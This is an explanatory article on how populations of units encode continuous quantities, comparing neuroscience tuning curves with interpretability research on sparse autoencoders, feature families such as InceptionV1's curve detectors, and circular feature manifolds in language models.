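# Population codes for continuous variables and the limits of single-feature interpretation

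## How a group of units can encode a continuous quantity

A population code represents a quantity through the joint activity of many units, none of which is sufficient alone. The units may be neurons in a brain or in an artificial neural network, and the quantity may be anything that varies continuously, such as the angle of an edge, an animal's position in a room or the number of characters so far in a line of text. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have recorded from cells whose activity varies gradually with such quantities. More recently, population codes have become a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the activity inside an artificial network represents. Much of the work in this field describes a network as a list of separate, labeled features, and it is not obvious how to label them when many units together represent a single quantity.

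### Tuning curves in the brain

The basic descriptive tool is the tuning curve, which gives a unit's average response at each value of the quantity. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned cell to a radio tuned to one station, because the cell responds mainly to values within a band.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light onto the retina. One cell fired strongly when the slit was vertical and did not respond when it was horizontal. As they turned the slit towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum. The cell preferred vertical slits because of the layout of its receptive field, the patch of retina where light affects its firing. The field had a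 long, vertical excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on either side, so a vertical slit lit only the strip, while a horizontal one lit more of the inhibitory regions than of the strip. Other cells had receptive fields oriented horizontally or obliquely.

The direction of arm movement is a second example. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, trained monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights spaced 45 degrees apart around it, and recorded from cells in the motor cortex. Of 323 cells active in the task, 241 changed their firing rate in an orderly way with the direction of movement. Each of these fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions farther from it. For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine function described the whole tuning curve: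 firing rate = b₀ + c₁ cos(θ − θ₀), where θ is the direction of movement, θ₀ the cell's preferred direction, b₀ its average rate and c₁ the most its rate rises above or falls below that average. Preferred directions differed from cell to cell, the curves overlapped, and few cells responded to only one of the eight directions. They concluded that a movement probably depends on many broadly tuned cells acting together, but did not determine how the cells' activity is combined.

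The third case is position. In 1971 John O'Keefe and his colleague Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that fired only when the animal was in one part of its enclosure, the cell's place field. Different cells had different fields, and the combined activity of many of them amounted to a map of the environment, according to the Nobel Prize's *The Brain's Navigational Place and Grid Cell System* (2014). Theorists usually model a place field as a Gaussian bump. *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (Wu, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a cell's firing rate falls off as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the animal's distance from the centre of the field and σ is the field's width. Most place cells have small fields and a minority have much larger ones.

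A tuning curve describes a unit's activity, but it can mislead when someone treats it as a mechanism. Kriegeskorte and Wei warn that doing so draws attention away from other influences on a cell's activity, including context and the network's internal dynamics. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* directly challenges the tuning account of the motor cortex. Finding that a unit's activity varies neatly with an angle does not show that anything downstream uses the unit to read the angle.

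### Eight units and one angle

A small artificial example makes the arithmetic visible. Take eight units whose preferred directions are 0, 45, 90 and so on up to 315 degrees. When the angle is θ, the unit with preferred direction φ responds with

r(θ) = 1 + cos(θ − φ).

This is the motor-cortex formula with both constants set to 1. Each response falls from 2 at the preferred direction to 0 at the opposite one. The responses for the angles +30 and −30 degrees are as follows.

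| Preferred direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response at +30° | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Response at −30° | 1.87 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 1.50 | 1.97 |

The unit with preferred direction 0 gives 1.87 at both 30 and −30 degrees. An observer who sees only that unit can tell that the angle is 30 degrees from zero, but not on which side. Every unit in the set has the same ambiguity, because a cosine takes each value between its extremes twice per turn. A second unit can resolve it. The 45-degree unit, for example, gives 1.97 at 30 degrees and 1.26 at −30 degrees.

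A simple way to combine all eight responses is to draw an arrow for each unit in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the unit's response, and add the arrows head to tail. For θ = 30 degrees, the sum has a component of 3.46 along the 0-degree axis and 2.00 along the 90-degree axis, so it points at exactly 30 degrees. The constant 1 in every response has no effect, since eight equal arrows spaced evenly around a circle cancel. The rest of the responses add up to 4 cos θ along the 0-degree axis and 4 sin θ along the 90-degree axis, so the sum points at θ for any value of θ.

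Neuroscientists call this sum the population vector. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (1988) describes each cell's contribution as a "vote" for its preferred direction, weighted in proportion to the change in its firing rate. The summed votes pointed in the direction of the arm movement well before the movement began. The preferred directions of real cells are not evenly spaced, and if they bunch together, the sum will generally lean towards the bunch. This bias is small when there are many cells spread over all directions.

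### The same responses as a circle

The eight responses to one angle form a list of eight numbers, and such a list can serve as the coordinates of a point in an eight-dimensional space. For an artificial network the corresponding object is the activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for one input. As θ goes once round from 0 to 360 degrees, the point moves along a closed path. The shape of the path follows from a school identity, cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ. Applied to all eight units together, it gives

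r(θ) = m + (cos θ) c + (sin θ) s,

where m is a list of eight ones, c lists the cosines of the eight preferred directions and s lists their sines. The lists c and s do not change with the angle. They are perpendicular to each other and each has length 2, so the path is a circle of radius 2 around the point m, and it lies entirely in one flat plane. Engineers exploit the same identity when they decode cursor movements from implanted electrodes: the method in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* fits cosine tuning by ordinary linear regression on the cosine and sine of the angle.

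The intrinsic dimension of such an object is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, which is one for a circle. Its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, which is two here. The other six of the eight available dimensions carry no information about the angle.

So the same data can be described as eight units, each with its own tuning curve, or as a single circle on which each angle is a position. The population vector is a weighted vote in the first description, and in the second it gives the point's two coordinates in the plane.

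Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a set of tuning curves fixes the distances between all the response patterns, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same distances. Rotating the response patterns together in their space preserves every distance and can change every tuning curve. In the example, two units that respond with 2 cos θ and 2 sin θ would trace a circle of the same size as the eight units do. Someone who knows only the circle therefore cannot tell whether two units or eight produced it, or whether the information is in a few selective units or in many. The circle still determines how well a decoder could tell any two angles apart, provided the noise is equally strong in all directions and does not depend on the angle.

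### What narrower tuning changes

The circle is flat because a cosine is the broadest bump there is on a ring: it completes one cycle and no more. A narrower bump needs faster waves as well. Any smooth symmetric tuning curve on a ring is a sum

f(δ) = a₀ + a₁ cos δ + a₂ cos 2δ + a₃ cos 3δ + …,

where δ is the distance from the preferred direction. Each term after the constant contributes a harmonic, a sine and cosine pair that completes a whole number of cycles over the full range. Across the population, every harmonic has its own plane. While the angle goes round once, the first harmonic carries the point once around a circle in one plane, the second carries it twice around a circle in another plane, and so on. The actual path is the sum of these motions, a closed loop that bends through all the planes at once.

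Squaring the original response and halving it, to keep the peak at 2, gives a narrower bump, 0.75 + cos δ + 0.25 cos 2δ, which has one extra harmonic. Raising the original response to the fourth power and dividing by 8 narrows the bump further and adds harmonics up to the fourth. With eight units, the fourth harmonic adds only one dimension instead of two, so the last row below has seven dimensions, not eight.

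| Response | Width at half height | Size of harmonics 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ambient dimension | Length of the loop | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + cos δ | 180° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 12.6 | 4 |
| (1 + cos δ)² / 2 | 131° | 1, 0.25, 0, 0 | 4 | 14.0 | 5 |
| (1 + cos δ)⁴ / 8 | 94° | 0.88, 0.44, 0.13, 0.02 | 7 | 16.3 | 6.7 |

The code at the far end of this progression has one unit per value, and each unit responds only to its own value. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that such a code fills as many dimensions as it has units. Of the codes in the progression, this is the one that a list of separate labels would describe best.

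The last column of the table concerns precision. Suppose each unit's response has independent noise of the same strength. Fisher information is the standard measure of how finely a decoder can distinguish neighbouring angles. For noise of unit variance, it is the sum of the squared slopes of all the tuning curves. Geometrically, this is the square of the speed at which the point moves along its path as the angle changes. When the point moves faster, neighbouring angles are farther apart, so the same amount of noise confuses fewer of them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best achievable typical error is about 2.9 degrees for the circle, 2.6 degrees for the squared response and 2.2 degrees for the fourth power.

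As a rule of thumb for bell-shaped curves, Kriegeskorte and Wei say that doubling the width halves the Fisher information. Twice as many units respond to any given value, but each slope halves, which divides the squared slopes by four. The eight-unit example, whose curves are already very broad, follows the rule only roughly. The rule also applies only to one-dimensional quantities. For a location on a plane, doubling the width makes four times as many units respond, which offsets the smaller slopes and leaves the Fisher information unchanged.

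Narrower tuning helps only a decoder that reads the higher harmonics, because they carry the extra precision. The population vector uses only the first harmonic. Without noise, it still returns the exact angle for all three codes. With noise, its typical error stays at 2.9 degrees for the squared response and rises to 3.3 degrees for the fourth power, because the first harmonic has shrunk.

Narrow tuning also has a drawback that is not captured by Fisher information, which compares only neighbouring values. On the circle, the response patterns for angles 90 degrees apart are 71 per cent as far apart as those for opposite angles. In the fourth-power code the figure is 86 per cent. Distance in this narrower code grows quickly with the difference in angle and then levels off, so the code separates similar angles well but is worse at distinguishing moderate differences from large ones. Kriegeskorte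 and Wei call narrow codes "splitters" and broad ones "lumpers". They also show with a toy simulation that bending a straight line of response patterns into a fold can preserve its length and Fisher information but reduce the total information about the stimulus, because noise can then push a point from one side of the fold to the other.

Kim, Fiete and Schwab (2020), in *Superlinear Precision and Memory in Simple Population Codes*, studied a ring of spiking cells that fire at random with average rates set by their tuning curves. They divided the decoding error into small local errors along the curve of population responses and rare large jumps to a distant part of it. Narrowing the tuning lengthens this curve and reduces the small errors. But it also leaves fewer cells responding to any one angle, which raises the chance that none of them fires in the time available. The decoder must then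 guess, and a random guess on a ring has a root-mean-square error of about 104 degrees.

Maximising Fisher information alone would give a tuning width that shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of cells, N, grows. When Kim and colleagues minimised the squared error instead, the best width shrank more slowly, as (log N)/N, and simulations with 64 to 2,048 cells matched this result. The (log N)/N formula is specific to cells that can fall silent, but the trade-off between distinguishing nearby values and avoiding large errors arises wherever a long curve has to fit into a limited space.

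### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Work on artificial networks usually starts instead from the single-feature account, in which a feature is a property of the input that the network represents by one direction in activation space. The strength of the activation along that direction measures how far the property is present. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions, each standing for one concept. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can read a concept's strength with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and can change it by adding or subtracting the concept's direction.

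A network seems to need far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few are active on any one input. When a feature shares its space with a curve, this interference can push points off the curve or along it, much as noise does in a brain. Curves also take up more dimensions than the one a single direction needs. A circle needs two, and a loop with several harmonics needs more.

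Because of superposition, the individual units of a network often have no clean meaning, and researchers look for the underlying directions instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write its training objective as

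minimise ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW).

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder matrix W turns it into a longer list of numbers, and the function ReLU replaces every negative number in that list with zero. The result, z, gives the strength of each dictionary entry. The rows of D are the dictionary entries, which are directions of length 1 called atoms, and the reconstruction zD is the sum of the atoms weighted by their strengths. The first term of the objective is the squared difference between x and zD. The second is a penalty R(z), weighted by λ, that grows as more entries of z become active. Some versions instead allow at most a fixed number k of active entries. The SAE must rebuild every activation vector as accurately as possible from as few atoms as possible, and it can add atoms but not subtract them. Researchers then label each atom by inspecting the inputs that activate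 it.

This procedure has difficulty with the eight-unit circle. The activation along any single direction in the eight-dimensional space is a constant plus a multiple of cos(θ − α), where α depends on the direction. Unless the direction is orthogonal to the plane and gives no information, two different angles can produce the same activation, just as they can for a single unit. Activation along one direction therefore cannot identify the angle, and a dictionary needs several atoms to describe it.

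The training objective has no term that groups those atoms or marks them as belonging to one quantity. Bhalla and colleagues observe that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve the shape of the representation somewhere in its activity. It remains uncertain whether the atoms divide that shape in a way a person can use.

There are three views on whether a list of separately labelled features can describe a continuous code. The first is that it can, provided the list includes feature families, which are sets of features that respond to the same quantity at different values. The curve detectors in vision networks are an example, since each responds to curves at its own range of orientations. The second view, which Bhalla and colleagues favour, is that the real unit of interpretation is the feature manifold, the curve or surface along which the quantity varies, and that single features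 are fragments of it. The third is that the two descriptions are equivalent. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* from the way a language model counts the characters in a line of text.

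## The case for families of discrete features

People who think a list of labelled features is enough to explain a network see no need for a new kind of unit for continuous quantities. A researcher can name each detector in a feature family, check the name by experiment and add it to the list. The members also respond to very similar things and connect to the rest of the network in very similar ways, so explaining one member explains most of what the others do. If this is right, continuous quantities are among the easier parts of a network to explain.

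The best-studied family is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same units at every position in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features, meaning directions in activation space, are the fundamental units of such networks, and that the weights between features form circuits that a person can read as algorithms. Many researchers doubted that single units had meanings at all. Curve detectors made a good test case because they lie between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which were more contentious.

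### Testing the curve detectors

The team studied ten units in a layer called mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. They first adjusted an image to make one unit respond as strongly as possible, which reliably produced a curve. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the unit's response, so the method shows what causes the unit to respond rather than what merely correlates with its response.

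Optimised images may be unrepresentative, so the team also looked at the photographs that activated each unit. The photographs that activated a unit most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation, while those that activated it less contained flatter or slightly rotated curves. But many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The groups matched different levels of activation.

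Plain drawings test more directly whether the units respond to curves rather than clocks. The team drew curves with a range of orientations and radii and recorded each unit's response, which reached up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Each unit responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. The tuning was not perfectly smooth, since barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes changed a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

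The team tested whether the units were versions of one feature by rotating photographs that activated one detector. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to respond, and so on around the circle. A detector's response falls to nearly zero when a curve is about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. The ten detectors are spread over 360 degrees, so only two or three respond to any one curve. In the eight-unit cosine code, almost every unit responds to every angle. The curve detectors are therefore much closer to a code with one unit per value, the kind of code that separate labels describe best.

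In an artificial network, researchers can also read from the weights where a unit's input comes from and where its output goes. The curve detectors take their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before, and the next layer combines them into detectors for complex shapes and three-dimensional curvature. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a network by hand to run the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights. Its neurons responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. The hand-built network, which had around 50,000 weights, lacked the original's tolerance of different colours and textures. As Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Zoom In*, these tests do not rule out a rare second cause of firing.

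### One weight pattern for many units

It is practical to set 50,000 weights by hand only if many of them repeat. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described the repetition as a form of equivariance, the property that transforming the input changes the representation in a matching, predictable way. In symbols, a function f is equivariant if

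f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. For the curve detectors, x is a patch of an image, f(x) is the list of ten activations and g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. On the left-hand side, g rotates the patch. On the right-hand side, it moves every activation along the list, by one place for each 36 degrees.

The eight-unit cosine code satisfies this definition exactly for rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Turning the stimulus from 30 to 75 degrees gives the responses 1.26, 1.87, 1.97, 1.50, 0.74, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.50, which is the list for 30 degrees moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping to the front. InceptionV1's curve detectors satisfy the definition only approximately. The network's design builds in equivariance to horizontal and vertical shifts of the image but not to rotations, so the rotated copies emerged in training.

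The same symmetry appears in the weights. If a rotation T turns unit a into T(a) and unit b into T(b), then, approximately,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The weight between two curve detectors thus depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations. Ten early detectors and ten later ones have 100 connections between them, but under this rule only ten of the connections can differ, one for each relative angle. Suppose w(β − α) is the weight from an early unit that prefers angle α to a later unit that prefers β, and r(α) is the early unit's response. The later unit then receives the input

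s(β) = Σ w(β − α) r(α),

summed over all the early units. Rotating the curve by one or more steps, δ in total, replaces r(α) with r(α − δ), and the sum becomes s(β − δ). The later family's responses move round by the same δ, so the later layer is equivariant too. Each connection in InceptionV1 is really a small grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image, and the grid has to rotate along with the detectors.

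Olah and colleagues demonstrated this with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. They chose these four because the weights were clean and the spacing was even. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The grids of weights rotate from one detector to the next.

In other circuits, only the inputs or only the outputs come in rotated versions. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes units the researchers had not expected, which respond to fine patterns on one side of a boundary and coarse patterns on the other. When the researchers generated varied images that all activated the same unit, every image contained this contrast. The network builds the whole family from the same two inputs, one for high and one for low frequencies, with a weight pattern that rotates from detector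 to detector. Elsewhere the network does the reverse, combining colour-contrast detectors of many orientations into a unit that responds to a patch of one colour surrounded by another, regardless of orientation. It combines curve detectors into circle detectors in a similar way.

Olah and colleagues compare an equivariant family to a function copied many times throughout a program. Once a reader recognises the copies, "you only need to understand it once". They also predicted that if a family is one feature in several orientations, a network with exact rotated copies built into it should learn the same families. To test this, they trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units came in 16 exact rotations and the other half did not change with rotation. Its accuracy was very poor, as they had not tried to tune it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b contained detectors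 for curves, object boundaries, divots and the parting of fur, all of which have counterparts in InceptionV1.

Natural families are less tidy than this. Some are missing rotated copies. A member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception that an explanation of the family would overlook. The researchers also had to find the families by going through the neurons. Some families don't involve a continuous quantity. In InceptionV1's middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. A reflection has only two settings, so two labels describe such a pair completely.

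### The missing curve detectors

The ten neurons in the curve family leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in their coverage of angle. The network also contains "double curve" detectors, which help to fill the gaps, but they respond to curves in two very different orientations, so no simple label fits them. If features are directions rather than neurons, however, a feature without its own neuron could still be present, spread over several neurons by superposition.

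*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such features. The SAE for mixed3b covered the part of the layer where earlier researchers had found most of the curve detectors. It was trained on ten positions sampled from each image, and its dictionary was eight times as large as its input. Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the learned features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in several of the orientations that no neuron covered.

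One double curve neuron separated mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose, which suggests that the neuron combines two regular members of the family. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey. Later experiments showed that many features in the layer extend beyond the part this SAE covered.

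The study strengthens the case for families, because the set of curve directions is more complete than the set of curve neurons. It is weaker evidence that the network has a fixed number of separate detectors. The number of atoms an SAE uses to cover a smooth curve depends on its dictionary and penalty. New atoms that fill gaps in the set of neurons therefore show that the network represents those angles, but not that it divides them up as the SAE does.

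To group the rotated copies, which an ordinary SAE leaves unconnected, Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, showed InceptionV1 each image in 32 versions, consisting of 16 rotations and their mirror images. Gorton trained a dictionary to predict the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original image alone. Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 segments, one for each version. To rotate a feature, one moves its segments round in order. The similarity of two features i and j is then the best match that any rotation or reflection g can produce,

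S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ)),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two dictionary entries and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. When Gorton mapped the features by this measure, they fell into clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier proposed for this layer. An ordinary SAE's features had visible structure within a family, but the boundaries between families were less distinct. Comparing the segments of a single entry also reveals its symmetry. Those of a curve detector match again only after a full turn, while those of a line detector match after half a turn.

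This is the most systematic evidence for feature families in InceptionV1, but it depends on more than a list of directions. A researcher has to choose the transformation in advance, which is easy for rotated pictures and harder for most quantities in text. Each dictionary entry is also already an ordered set of directions that follows one feature through 16 rotations. One of Gorton's clusters, for divots and corners, ranges continuously from angular to rounded shapes. Gorton also cites evidence that the curve-detector features together form a manifold, which is expected if the network represents continuous variables as curves and surfaces.

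### Units tuned to number

Number is less regular than orientation, because its scale does not form a circle and no simple operation on the input turns every number into the next. Neuroscientists found cells in monkeys that respond most to a particular number of items, and researchers later found similarly tuned units in networks trained to recognise objects in pictures. A feature family for number would consist of such units, each with a bell-shaped tuning curve around its own preferred number. A monotonic unit, whose activity only rises or only falls as the number grows, fits the single-feature account without a family.

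Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for both kinds in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activity of individual neurons. In every model, the best neuron's activity correlated strongly with the number (0.68 to 0.98) on examples not used to select that neuron.

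The tuning shapes they found depended on how they selected the neurons. Ranking neurons by linear correlation with the number returned only monotonic ones. This was almost inevitable, because a neuron that peaks midway between 1 and 40 and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of zero, however reliable its tuning. They therefore also fitted a quadratic curve to each neuron's responses, and counted the neuron as bell-shaped if the quadratic fitted clearly better than a straight line and peaked inside the range. Every model contained bell-shaped neurons by this criterion, but their share among the 30 best-tuned neurons varied widely.

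A neuron that peaks at 17 might detect the digits "17" rather than the quantity. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared each neuron's tuning curve for digits with its curve for spelled-out words such as "seventeen". The table gives the correlation between the two curves for some of the larger models, averaged over all of each model's well-tuned bell-shaped neurons.

| Model | Bell-shaped share of the best-tuned neurons | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
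|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 27% | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0.64 |

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlations were mostly between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. Many neurons with bell-shaped responses in these models seem to respond to something more general than a particular token. However, the margin over random neurons was modest in some models, and the Qwen results are weaker. The quadratic test is also better at detecting broad bumps and could easily miss a neuron that responds to 17 and little else. So there is good evidence that discrete number-tuned units exist, but much less evidence that they form a family like the curve detectors, whose members cover the whole range and share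 a weight pattern.

Wu and colleagues also derived the best code for a model that represents number by a single coordinate φ(n) with a fixed amount of noise. They assumed that training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to how often they occur, p(n). Maximising the sum of p(n) log φ′(n), with the total range of φ held fixed, gives φ′(n) ∝ p(n), so the coordinate changes fastest where numbers are most common. If frequency falls off as 1/n, then φ(n) grows as log n. This optimal coordinate is monotonic, but the whole population carries it, so individual neurons need not have monotonic tuning. Bell-shaped units can carry it jointly, just as eight overlapping bumps carry one angle. Monotonic and bell-shaped neurons in the same model may therefore be parts of the same code.

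### Position as a set of regions

Three continuous features, one for each axis, would be enough to specify a point in space. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, found a different arrangement in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional objects. In this study, the model encoded each object as 4,096 vectors, each corresponding to a point on the object. Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 atoms on these vectors, allowing about eight active atoms per vector. Most atoms carried information about position along a single axis. Each of these was active inside one or more stripes and inactive elsewhere, rather than growing stronger with distance along the axis.

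They then weakened atoms to zero in steps of 5 per cent, in 848,000 separate interventions across 53,000 objects. In the reconstructions they examined, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere. If an atom's strength encoded a coordinate, those parts should have slid along the axis instead. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, rose quickly over a short interval and then levelled off, and the transition was sharper for interventions with larger effects. When they replaced one atom with another for the same axis, the affected parts moved to the second atom's region and kept their local shape.

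Miao and colleagues attribute this to how training adjusts features. If a vector is a sum of directions eⱼ with strengths αⱼ, the part of each training update that changes eⱼ is proportional to αⱼ. The network therefore learns a feature mainly from inputs where that feature is strongly present. They argue that this favours features that are either clearly on or clearly off.

The stripes alone are weak evidence for a discrete code, because an SAE that can use only a few atoms at a time may also divide a continuous code into regions. The interventions are better evidence, but a continuous code can also produce sudden jumps. Weakening an atom moves the activation vector along a straight line, generally off the curve that encodes the variable. Suppose a decoder reads an angle from a ring of radius 2, and an intervention moves the point straight across the ring from 6 degrees, passing 0.2 from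 the centre. Halfway to the centre, the decoded angle is still only 11 degrees. It then swings from 45 to 135 degrees over a tenth of the path before levelling off, even though every point on the ring represents a different angle.

### What the labels leave out

A list can label every feature in a family correctly and still omit the relations that make them a family. Suppose someone labels the ten curve detectors A to J and describes each one only with a picture of its preferred curve. The list omits that C lies between B and D, that J is next to A and how far apart the neighbours are. But equivariance moves activations from each detector to its neighbour, and the weight rule depends on the angle between detectors. Without the order and spacing, the 100 connections between two layers must again be described separately. A label such as "curve at 72 degrees" supplies the missing information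 only because the number places the detector on a circle, so the explanation then uses the circle as well as the list.

The arrangement can be more complicated than a single ring. InceptionV1's colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. Moving halfway round the colour wheel swaps the two hues, which has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees. This connection between hue and orientation is a property of the whole family, so labelling each detector separately would miss it.

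In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discusses when a group of one-dimensional features is better understood as one multidimensional feature. He suggests testing for continuity. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, then points between the two days have a meaning that a list of seven features, one per day, leaves out. The curve detectors seem to pass this test, since a curve halfway between two preferred orientations partially activates the detectors for both.

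The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* objects more broadly that if the descriptions of features contained all the important structure, a map of the feature directions should look like random scatter, but real maps contain a great deal of structure. If features with similar descriptions naturally have similar directions, that would explain clusters, but not regular spacing within a cluster or a row of features that closes into a ring.

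Even someone who accepts that a family of features needs an order has to find its members before arranging them, which is difficult in practice. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares SAE features to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. Gorton's method groups the features by applying a known transformation, while Goodfire has since developed dictionaries whose basic unit is a small subspace instead of a single direction.

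## The case for curves and surfaces as the unit of interpretation

Those who treat the feature manifold as the unit of interpretation consider the order of its values part of the feature, though a list of labels leaves that order out. On this view, a network that represents the days of the week has one feature with seven values, and this feature needs at least two dimensions. The separate directions are coordinates that locate a day but have little meaning on their own.

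Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees. The horizontal coordinate is then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A researcher who studied this direction alone might accurately label it "near Monday". Rotating the axes gives another direction that could just as accurately be labeled "near Thursday", and neither label shows that the network represents the week.

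### When a feature cannot be split

A researcher can put any two features side by side and call the pair one two-dimensional feature, so the view needs a criterion for when the pair is really a single thing. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In their definition, a feature assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to every input on which it is active. A multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the groups are independent:

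p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable, and give the latitude and longitude of a place as an example. The other condition is that the feature is a mixture of parts that do not occur together:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b).

Here a fraction w of the inputs has b = 0, written δ(b), and the rest lie elsewhere. The paper's example is dog breed, with a separate direction for each breed. A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation.

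If the points in a scatter plot fill a square evenly, a point's horizontal position gives no information about its vertical position, so the square is separable. If they form a plus sign, every point has one coordinate equal to zero, so the plus sign is a mixture. A ring is not separable, because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, however the ring is rotated. It is also not a mixture, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

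Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations,

S = min I(a; b),

where mutual information is the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fits into a narrow straight band,

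M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where f is the point, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. One synthetic feature that the team built to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and a reducible one scored 0.37 bits and 0.64.

Seven equally common days, spaced evenly around a circle without noise, would have an S of 1.95 bits. Their M would be at least 2/7, or 0.29, because a line can be drawn through any two points. The weekday representation in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.48.

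The scores depend only on the distribution of the points, which can give odd results when a quantity has few values. Four equally common seasons at the corners of a square would be perfectly separable, even though they form a cycle just as the days of the week do. With the axes parallel to the sides, one coordinate separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, the other separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, and neither gives any information about the other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and does not test how a model uses the representation.

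### Finding circles among SAE atoms

The team used SAEs to look for irreducible features without choosing the quantity in advance. Two atoms can span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on almost every input, so the sparsity penalty favours many atoms that point in different directions around the circle, with only a few active at a time. In a toy experiment with a single circle, the sparsity penalty was 1.93 for an SAE with two atoms and about 1.28 for one with ten. The ten atoms settled in different places in different training runs, so no particular set of directions was the natural one. Neighbouring atoms on a circle point in similar directions, so grouping a dictionary's atoms by the angles between them should gather the atoms of one feature.

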